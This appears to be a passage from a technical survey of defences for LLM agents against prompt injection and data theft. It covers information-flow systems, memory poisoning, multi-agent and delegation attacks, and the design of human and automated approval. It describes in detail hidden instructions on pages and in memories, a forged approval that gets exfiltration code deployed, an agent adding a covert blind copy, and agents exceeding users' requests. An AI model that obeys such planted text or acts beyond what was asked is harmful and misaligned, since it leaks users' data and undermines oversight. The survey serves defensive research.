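CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each sensitive call.

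For the price comparison, the program would find the quote, open the supplier's page, extract both prices and write the difference into the budget. The program may contain conditions, such as skipping the edit if the prices match, but nothing on the page can add a step. CaMeL differs here from FIDES, whose planner can read an untrusted variable and change its plan, though reading it taints the session.

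Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes, according to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks with every model tested, even without the policy checks. This could mean that separating CaMeL's two models provides most of the protection, or that the attacks have become too weak to show what the separation contributes. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because leading models now resist its injections without any defence.

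CaMeL also has no proof comparable to the one for FIDES, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in its tracking. Suppose a program should not reveal whether a bank balance is above some limit. CaMeL blocks an email that depends directly on the balance, but this version gets through:

```
tmp = true
rich = true
if balance > limit:  tmp = false
if tmp:              rich = false
if rich:             send email
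```

If the balance is above the limit, `tmp` becomes false and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips the next assignment, so `rich` stays true. `rich` also keeps its public label, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. The email therefore goes out and reveals that the balance is above the limit.

This example shows how easily a tracking system can miss a flow. It came from the computer scientist J. S. Fenton and already appeared in Denning's 1976 paper. An outsider would probably find it hard to exploit in CaMeL, though, because the model that writes the program doesn't read the outsider's text.

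Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that its tracking is sound. With enforcement on, their agent completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### PRUDENTIA and the number of approvals

Blocked calls make these systems look worse than they would in practice, where a product could ask the user instead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier comparisons were unfair because the secured agents had to finish without help, while the ordinary agents would have needed a person to approve every consequential action to be safe.

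Two proposed measures are based on how many human approvals an agent needs. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals across the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the usual completion rate.

PRUDENTIA is an agent that adds planning to FIDES. It has access to the labels and the rules for each tool, and it must justify opening an untrusted variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

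These are the AgentDojo results with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with session labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

PRUDENTIA completed 9 percentage points more of the tasks than FIDES without any approval. It reduced approvals most with another model, o4-mini, where it needed 19.2 and FIDES needed 36.8, or 1.9 times as many. With that model, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES, 73.2% against 75.7%.

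The table also supports the simplest approach, session labels. They cut the number of approvals by a third compared with asking about every consequential action, and the agent completed the same share of tasks. A developer who can't rebuild an agent around hidden variables could still benefit a good deal from labels that trigger an approval request.

In a second benchmark, WASP, agents used simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit with hostile text hidden in the posts. The text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals. But WASP's users only asked the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never had to read a stranger's text to decide what to do next.

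Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop those caused by an attack. People may make mistakes, and endorsement makes those mistakes more serious. After a user endorses an email containing a hidden instruction, the agent treats the instruction as trusted and can act on it without asking the user again.

### Getting a tainted session working again

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, goes further in dealing with marks that accumulate. When an agent needs to read something untrusted, the software starts a temporary copy of the session, which reads the text and takes on the untrusted mark. The copy can't return free text, only an answer in a format fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a list. The software then discards the copy. If the developer's policy accepts the answer as trusted, the original session keeps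 its old marks. When APPA blocks a call, it also lists what could make the call acceptable, such as a manager's approval for that one call.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models on two benchmarks and recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. One benchmark, which they designed themselves, has 20 multi-step office scenarios. APPA completed 87% to 91% of these tasks. Two versions of FIDES that the team set up completed 36% to 46%, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. This comparison overstates APPA's advantage because the FIDES versions had no rules for several things the benchmark tested, such as the order of required steps.

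Comparing APPA with reduced versions of itself is more informative. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, APPA completed 88% of the office tasks. It completed 56.5% without the temporary copies and 35% without the suggested remedies, though no attack succeeded in either case. Blocking alone was enough for security here, but the agent needed a way to recover from a block to be useful.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report the widest tests, on eight benchmarks with three families of models. Before each call, PACE checks whether untrusted text or protected data could lead to an unsafe effect, and whether the user's request authorises the effect. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an agent without defences. They tested a looser version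 than their proofs cover, one that can restore some calls that the tracking had blocked. When they switched the parts off one at a time, they found that most of the security came from comparing effects with the user's request. This suggests that tracking works best alongside a check of what the user asked for.

Conflux, by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, records who wrote each piece of text instead of labeling it trusted or untrusted. An action may go ahead only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to take that action. For example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report by Ben. The update goes through if both are allowed to change the record. This rule is close to David C's advice on limiting a model's privileges. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many tasks an agent could complete this way.

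### Wrong labels and decisions about release

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. They also treat the user's own messages as public by default, so the agent could send a secret in the request to outsiders unless the developer changes that setting. If the printing supplier's website were labelled "trusted" because the company is a known partner, the intruder's paragraph would be labelled trusted too. FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA also assume that the tools are not malicious, so they don't protect against a hostile tool description.

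Tools often come with no labels. APPA lets an agent use such a tool but records its results as unknown. If the agent later tries to use those results in a sensitive call, the software has to establish a label or block the call. This is safer than guessing, and it spares developers from labelling every tool before they start.

Even with correct labels, somebody has to decide when private data may leave. An assistant that may never use private information in a message can't arrange a doctor's appointment. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that researchers classify rules for such releases by what is released, who may release it, where and when. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declare data public, just as they can endorse it as trusted, but decided against it because whether data should be public usually depends on the situation. PRUDENTIA therefore asks the user about each call.

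Other systems use a model for part of this decision. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* by Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), ordinary software intercepts every attempt to write or share something, and an isolated model compares the proposed output with the protected records. The model doesn't see the conversation, so an attacker can't prompt it directly. Across the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks. These are good results, but relying on a model's comparison is less certain than blocking the connection.

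### Leaks through the choice of action

An agent can reveal a secret through what it does, even if no call contains secret data. If the office assistant opens a supplier's cancellation page right after reading the user's mail, the supplier can guess what the mail said. Denning called this an implicit flow, in contrast to an explicit flow, where a program copies the data itself.

FIDES prevents only explicit flows. Costa and colleagues write that a stronger guarantee would be too restrictive, because after reading something secret the agent could call almost no tools with publicly visible effects. The leaks FIDES allows may each be small, but they can add up, as Ayush Paul's website showed.

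Shim and colleagues show that an agent can leak information through inaction. Their attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented statements about someone's health and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete the true statements, so the attacker learns which ones are true. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7% of the protected items leaked this way under an existing prompt-based defence, and none leaked under the new system.

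Blocked calls can also leak information. Denning warned in 1976 that a program could deliberately break the rules to send a signal, which its owner would read in the record of failed operations. Garby and colleagues found a similar leak in CaMeL, which retries a program after the policy blocks it. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and nothing limits the number of attempts.

### Plans that depend on a stranger's text

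For some tasks, the agent has to read untrusted text to know what to do next. A user might ask it to check the latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks in this group, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior that prompt injections exploit.

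If the plan needs only a small fact, the isolated model can answer in a fixed form. For the meeting request, the planner needs only a yes or no, and the isolated model can then copy the details into the calendar tool without showing them to the planner. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar design for bug reports, in which the isolated model may return one of three words. A hostile report can convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the main agent each time, which is far too little for an instruction to look up password-reset emails.

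A short answer can still be false. A stranger's email could make the isolated model answer "yes" when nobody has asked for a meeting, or choose the wrong severity for a bug. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well they work.

Other tasks can't be reduced to a short answer. If the user wants the agent to carry out a page of instructions from a colleague, the agent has to read the page. FIDES can allow this, but reading the page taints the session, and most consequential calls then fail. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse the page. CaMeL can't let the page determine the plan. Labels can show the user who wrote the instructions, but a person still has to decide whether the agent should follow them.

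## What if the three capabilities are spread over several sessions or agents?

Session marks, and the fresh start that Meta's Rule of Two allows, work only if a stranger's text doesn't carry over into later sessions. But an agent can save the text to memory, write it to a file or pass it to another agent. Each session can then follow the rule even though the sessions together make the theft possible.

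### Memory

Many assistants save information about their users and load it into later sessions. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested an attack on this feature with a simulated email assistant. The attack needs two sessions:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions to forward anything the user says about, for example, tax. The user asks the assistant to read the inbox, and the instructions end up in its memory.
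2. In a later session, the user asks a tax question and mentions their income. The saved instructions enter the context window with the question, and the assistant emails the question to the attacker.

No data leaves in the first session. In the second, the assistant doesn't open an email or a web page, so a host that checks only tool results never sets the untrusted mark. Software often also puts memories into the system prompt, which models trust more than tool results.

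Das and colleagues put 100 ordinary sessions between the two steps and used an automated search to improve the attacker's email. Without defences, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% of the time against GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, ran the benchmark on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, while Kimi K2.5 failed 80% of the time with two types of memory.

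*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems over long series of tasks. The researchers added hostile text to one tool result in the first session and checked whether GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted in any later session. It did so in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system, and in 30% to 71% after the researchers optimised the text. The attacker's goal varied, so these aren't rates of data theft.

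Deleting the original memory may not end the attack. When an agent obeyed a saved instruction, it could save a record of what it had done, and that record could pass the instruction on. Yang and colleagues saw such copies in all five systems.

Some agents also keep standing instructions in files, which they trust as if the user had written them. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that people now commonly share these files online, so a user may install a stranger's instructions by hand.

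### Shared files and tickets

Agents that never communicate directly can still affect each other through a file or ticket that one writes and another reads. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, Sidot (2026) built a chain of five agents for a fictional software company. The first sorted incoming issues, the second wrote code, the third scanned it for security problems, the fourth reviewed it, and the fifth approved and deployed it.

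The attacker could only file an issue. In it, the attacker requested a feature to report usage statistics, but the requested code would send the program's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to an outside address. With the security scanner in place, the chain deployed this code in 2 of 40 runs, and in 4 of 40 when the attacker falsely claimed that the company had already approved the feature. Without the scanner, the version with the false approval succeeded in up to 11 of 20 runs.

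The scanner passed about 80% of the code that came with the false approval. Some approval notes mentioned the environment variables and cited the false approval as the reason to accept them. None of the agents had to read or send out a password, because the deployed program would do both. A review of each agent's access to private data could therefore miss the danger.

Sidot works for Senthex, which makes a firewall for language models. Sidot tested only one scenario, in a simulated deployment and mostly with older models such as GPT-4o, so the success rates may not apply to a current product.

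Data can also leak through a shared folder. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in professional workspaces, a planted note led an agent to write a project's passphrase into a shared folder, where any person or agent with access could read it. Attacks of this type succeeded 67% of the time with GLM 5.3 Flash and 37% with another model.

### Delegation

An agent can also give part of its task to a second agent and receive only a summary. This is routine in programming tools, where a strong model often sends a cheaper one to search files. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested how well the strong model can judge the summary it receives.

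They planted forged records among genuine ones and asked questions whose answers depended on which record the agent believed. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

| Who read the files in Claude Code | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 itself | 1 of 180 |
| A second Opus 5, reporting to the first | 0 of 180 |
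| Claude Haiku 4.5, reporting to Opus 5 | 75 of 180 |

Delegation alone did no harm here, since a second Opus 5 made no mistakes. But when Opus 5 read the files itself, it noticed the missing reference every time, whereas Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus 5 still accepted the forgery in 21 of those 96 runs, so a warning in the summary helped but wasn't reliable.

The experiment concerned false information, not data theft. The agents resisted explicit hidden commands in every setting where Wang and Mannby tested such commands, and the attack failed in a code repository, where the facts were easy to check. The experiment is still relevant to theft because a summary can remove the signs that a text came from a stranger. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "laundering" for rewriting that makes a text seem to have more authority than its source.

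Commands can also pass between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that in a test system of six agents, injections sent from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for injections in tool results.

### The office assistant as two agents

Suppose a developer splits the office assistant into a reader, which can fetch web pages, and a sender, which can read the user's files and send messages. Neither can search the mailbox, because emails would give an agent both private data and strangers' text. The reader therefore has untrusted content and external communication, and the sender has private data and external communication, so both comply with the Rule of Two.

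The two agents share a notes file. The user has the printing supplier's quote saved in their files and asks the assistant to compare it with the supplier's website and email the difference to a colleague. The reader opens the price page, where the hidden paragraph now says that the quoted price is valid only if the customer emails its account records to a certain address. The reader copies this into the notes as a condition of the offer. The sender reads the notes, finds the records and prepares the email.

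The sender now has all three capabilities, although its tools haven't changed. The user may still see an approval prompt, but the email will look like part of the job. If the host treats the notes as one of the user's own files, it won't mark the sender's session as untrusted.

The file can also carry private details from the sender to the reader, and a hostile page can then get the reader to put those details into a web address. The developer can prevent this by letting only the reader write to the file and only the sender read it. The hidden paragraph could still reach the sender, and there are two main ways to deal with that.

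| What the notes file contains | What the hidden paragraph can do | Effect on the email the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Tell the sender to email private files | None |
| Only a product code, a price and a date | Change the price | None, if these fields are enough |
| Free text labelled as untrusted | Tell the sender to email private files, but the host stops the email | The user has to approve it |

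With fixed fields, ordinary software rejects anything that isn't a known product code, a valid date or a price below 10,000. Counting pennies, there are a million such prices, so the price field can carry about 20 bits, far too few for an instruction to email the account records. Adding a comments field would remove this protection.

With labels, the host records that the note came from the supplier's website. When the sender reads the note, the host sets the untrusted mark on the sender's session, as if the sender had opened the page. The host must keep this record itself, because an agent under an attacker's influence could report a false label. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) proposes keeping such a record in the MCP layer.

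Das and colleagues tested labels that stay with memories. No attack succeeded, but once the assistant had read the inbox or a tainted memory, it couldn't send email for the rest of the session, so it couldn't answer a message it had just read. The method also depends on every tool updating the labels correctly. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same defence with GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two types of memory, because the search tool had marked the session as untrusted in one place and the send tool checked another.

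### PerMIT

Jiang and colleagues designed PerMIT, published in October 2026, to let an agent use untrusted memories without reading them first. As in FIDES, the main model sees only a placeholder for each memory, and an isolated model searches the memories themselves. A checkpoint shows the exact text and its source to a person or another model before the main model can read it or pass it to a sensitive tool.

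In their example, an agent looks up a dentist online, and one search result contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a relative. The agent drafts the email with a placeholder for the number, then searches its memory to fill it in. The checkpoint shows the result to a reviewer, who can accept the number for use in emails or reject the hidden instruction if the search returned that instead.

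Jiang and colleagues proved two properties and checked the proofs in Lean. First, everything that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something a reviewer accepted for that tool. Second, untrusted memories can't influence the agent except through what the checkpoint displays. The proofs assume that the software labels sources correctly and displays the text faithfully, and they can't guarantee that the reviewer decides well.

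No attack in the *Trojan Hippo Bench* tests succeeded when a model was the reviewer. Even a checkpoint that accepted everything kept the success rate at 10% or below, so the reviewer's decisions account for only a small part of the result. The researchers also didn't adapt the attacks to the reviewing models, which a real attacker could try.

The main drawback is that the reviewing model rejects some harmless information. The main model rejected 9% to 14% of harmless items when it reviewed its own requests, and two small models rejected 8% to 32%. The assistant scored 83% to 93% on ordinary tasks with self-review, compared with 25% to 67% with the label policy on the same four models. PerMIT also searches memory differently, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody has measured how well people would do at the checkpoint, or how long they would take.

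Once a user accepts an item for use with a tool, it stays accepted for that tool, even if the agent later uses it for a different purpose. For example, if a user accepts a bank account number for one email and a stranger's address for another, the agent may later send the number to that address without asking again.

PerMIT can also pool decisions from many users, so that a shared memory becomes available without further checks once enough of them have accepted it. In a test with communities of AI agents, none of 12 planted instructions became available this way. The risk was higher in simulations where reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might.

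### Conflux

Conflux (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, November 2026) requires everyone whose text influenced an action to have permission to take it. This rule can also work across sessions and agents if the record of contributors stays with the text. When the reader copies the supplier's paragraph into the notes, the software must list the supplier as a contributor. If it lists only the reader, the supplier's lack of permission no longer blocks the action.

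The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- Every action passes through the check.
- The record includes everyone who influenced the action, and copying never removes a name.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one the software checked, under the permissions in force at that moment.
- The contributors are known, and there is at least one.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway and delivers one honest message while holding back another that contradicts it. The attacker has influenced the agent, but only the honest sender appears in the record.

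Conflux would also block some work the user wants. The supplier has no permission to edit the budget, so the assistant couldn't enter a price from the supplier's website. If an action is unrelated to the page, the assistant could act first and read the page afterwards, or read the page in a separate branch. Reordering doesn't help when the action depends on the page.

The proof doesn't cover data theft, because it treats messages as disclosures, which need separate rules. It also doesn't cover agents that delegate to each other. The evidence so far comes from small formal models and from AgentDojo runs in which the agents only read data. Conflux is therefore a promising rule for actions such as editing the budget, but it has not yet been tested as a defence for the split assistant.

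### Where to draw the boundary

The boundary should include everything through which a stranger's text can still influence an action. A developer can find it by tracing the text and every copy, summary and memory made from it. Any agent or session that reads one of these is inside the boundary, and the developer should assess their combined capabilities.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list where to look: the context window, the session's history, persistent memory, the files and websites the agent works with, and any agents it delegates to. They recommend recording a text's source each time it moves between these places. Memory software often loses this information when it merges entries. In tests they cite, the software kept a claim but dropped the limits on the claim's use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

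A path ends where software reduces the text to values that can't contain an instruction. It may also end where a reviewer with good enough judgement accepts the exact text. Marking a memory as invalid isn't always enough. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored withdrawn company policies alongside their replacements in five memory systems, and none enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two systems returned both versions and ranked the withdrawn one first, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Labelling each memory's origin wouldn't have helped, because the old policies came from a trusted source.

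This boundary can be very wide. If all of a company's agents use the same ticket system and outsiders can create tickets, the boundary may include every agent that reads them. The developer can narrow it by withholding the customer's own words from any agent that can read private data and send it out, and giving that agent only fixed fields from each ticket, such as a customer number and a category.

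## Should approval attach to the call, the tool set or the session?

A developer who knows which agents and sessions a stranger's text can reach still has to decide when to ask a person for permission. Most products ask before individual tool calls. A product could also ask when the user chooses the tools, when a session becomes dangerous, or when data is about to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

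### Four units of approval

| Unit | What the approver sees | When the question comes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | One action, ideally with its full arguments | Just before the action | Earlier steps that make the action harmful |
| Tool set | The agent's tools and what they can do together | Before the session starts, and again if the tools change | Everything the agent reads and does afterwards |
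| Session | The next call, and what the agent has already read | When the agent has read both private data and untrusted content and tries to send something out | Which text prompted the call, and any harm that doesn't involve sending data out |
| Data flow | A piece of data, its origin and its destination | When the data is about to break a rule | Wrong labels, and false statements from a permitted source |

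Products rely heavily on call-level approval and on limits set in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, and 16 let users set limits such as which folders the agent could reach. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, although researchers had published eight papers on the idea.

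### The case for approving calls

An agent that reads hostile text and forms a harmful plan does no harm until a call carries out the plan. A check just before the call is therefore the last chance to prevent the harm, and by then the call's arguments are fixed. When the office assistant is about to send a message, its user can see the recipient, the text and the attachments, whereas at set-up the user could see only that the assistant had a tool for sending messages.

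This advantage depends on showing the reviewer the call's real arguments. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to the attacker's address. All 15 language models acting as reviewers approved the email when the request used the agent's own description, which left out the blind copy, but all 15 refused when trusted software wrote the request from the actual call. Across all the attacks in this test, the reviewers caught 30% with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the software's. The result may not hold for human reviewers, but they can't object to a recipient they never see either.

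An approval given just before a call also has less time to go out of date. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security flaws, since fixed, from three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as someone rewriting a script after the user approved it. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action check the approval again when the action takes effect. This check matters more for a plan or a session, where hours may pass between the approval and the action.

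Destructive calls need a check even when the agent has read nothing hostile, because the agent can still do damage by accident. Willison treats such accidents as a separate safety problem from agents following a stranger's instructions.

### What a single call doesn't show

The main objection to approving calls is that the reviewer sees only one step of a sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the request would look the same if the file contained only the totals.

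Hossain and colleagues tested how much more a reviewer needs to see. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval request. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
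| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Adding the arguments helped, and then adding the history helped almost as much. The last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance, because only 20 people saw each version. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests both with and without the statement of the combined effect. Half of the requests were harmful, so these volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees a dangerous request once a month.

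People also tend to focus on the wrong calls for preventing data theft. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. This habit helps prevent accidents, but reads bring hostile text and private data together, and a web fetch, which looks like a read, can then send the data out.

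Some requests are hard to judge even when the user can see the exact command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without prompting the user, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

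### How people answer repeated prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Neither figure directly measures attention to safety. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, which users should approve, and users may reject a plan because it wouldn't produce what they want. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more when asked about a whole task than when asked repeatedly about single commands.

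More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, of whom only 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its performance didn't change with session length.

The check blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, and 800 that they had approved. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands in this study, only six more than the check alone.

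Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The setting was also artificial, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, at least for the first few prompts of the day.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work.

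Many users turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Asking for approval on every call may therefore lead users to disable the prompts entirely.

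### An automated check that uses the session

Anthropic's check approves or blocks one call at a time, but it also uses the session's history. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check's input includes the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. The input excludes the tools' results, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the check directly. It also excludes the agent's explanations, which might lead the check to approve something it shouldn't.

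File reads and edits inside the current project skip the check, while shell commands, web fetches and outside tools go through it. This division protects against data theft better than the usual consequence tiers, which let web fetches run automatically. In the printing supplier example, such a check would receive a request about prices, then a mailbox search for password resets, then a web address containing a reset link. It could detect that the user hadn't asked for this without access to the hidden paragraph.

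The check leaves out the tools' results, so if an agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search result or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better resistance to prompt injection.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported three tests of the check:

- It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees.
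- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.
- It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session's context as the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

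Other parts of the system also depend on more than the current call. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The check also examines the handover when one agent gives work to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as the user's. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends this kind of review well beyond programming.

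### Approving tools before the agent starts

Approving the tool set takes one decision instead of dozens, and the user can make it before there is any pressure to finish a task. In practice, most applications treat installing a tool as the sign of trust, according to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers. But users tend to install tool servers one at a time, so they may never be asked to approve the combination.

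A better approval request would show the user that the assistant can read their mail, open any web page and send data out. But almost every useful assistant can do all three, so most people would have to say yes. The request is more useful if it offers alternatives, such as limiting the assistant to a list of websites or keeping the mailbox in a separate session.

Permissions set in advance can also be a poor fit for later situations. Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that one traveller may want an agent to send their passport details to a specialist booking service, while another never would. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that users could not inspect or control very well.

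An experiment with people outside the software industry gives some evidence against relying on users to write rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond its assigned tasks. One group approved actions one at a time. Another set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

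Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, while those who wrote rules blocked 39.6%. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules accounted for only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

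The test involved no attacker, and users might welcome some of the actions outside the task. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some people specifically for the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. The result is a reason for caution about asking users to write general rules, but it isn't evidence against software that examines a tool set and identifies which combinations can leak data.

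### Approval that depends on the session

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe the risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". They suggest that an application could tighten its approvals after a tool brings in untrusted content. The application could do this by marking the session.

Meta's Rule of Two also applies to the session. It requires supervision for an agent that has all three risky properties in one session, but leaves the developer to decide which calls the supervisor should see. Meta also suggests that tools could carry labels showing which of the properties they involve, so that software could allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval.

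Many products let a user approve a type of call once and then don't ask again until the session ends. Wang and colleagues warn that such permissions, like "always allow", keep widening what an agent can do, and that no product has a principled way to narrow it again. If the user allows all web fetches while the assistant is reading public price lists, the permission still applies after the assistant opens the company's accounts.

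*SkillGuard* (2026), a proposed permission system for agent skills, partly addresses this. When the user chooses "allow this session", the permission keeps the limits of the original request, so approval to read one folder doesn't extend to another. A host could go further and cancel permissions for outgoing calls as soon as a session has both marks. The user would then have to approve the next web fetch again, because conditions would have changed since the first approval.

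### Checking where the arguments came from

Session marks can show that an agent has read a stranger's text but not whether that text influenced a particular call. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the decision at the call and also checks where the call's arguments came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the account named in a bill, and a hostile message gets the agent to use a different account number. The tool and the amount are what the user wanted, so a check on those alone would let the payment through. ToolFence blocks it because the account number didn't come from the bill.

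Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no untrusted text. It then writes a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, where its sensitive arguments may come from, the stage of the task at which it may be used and how many times it may be used. Ordinary software checks every call against these permissions. If the agent needs to do something they don't cover, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies adding a permission.

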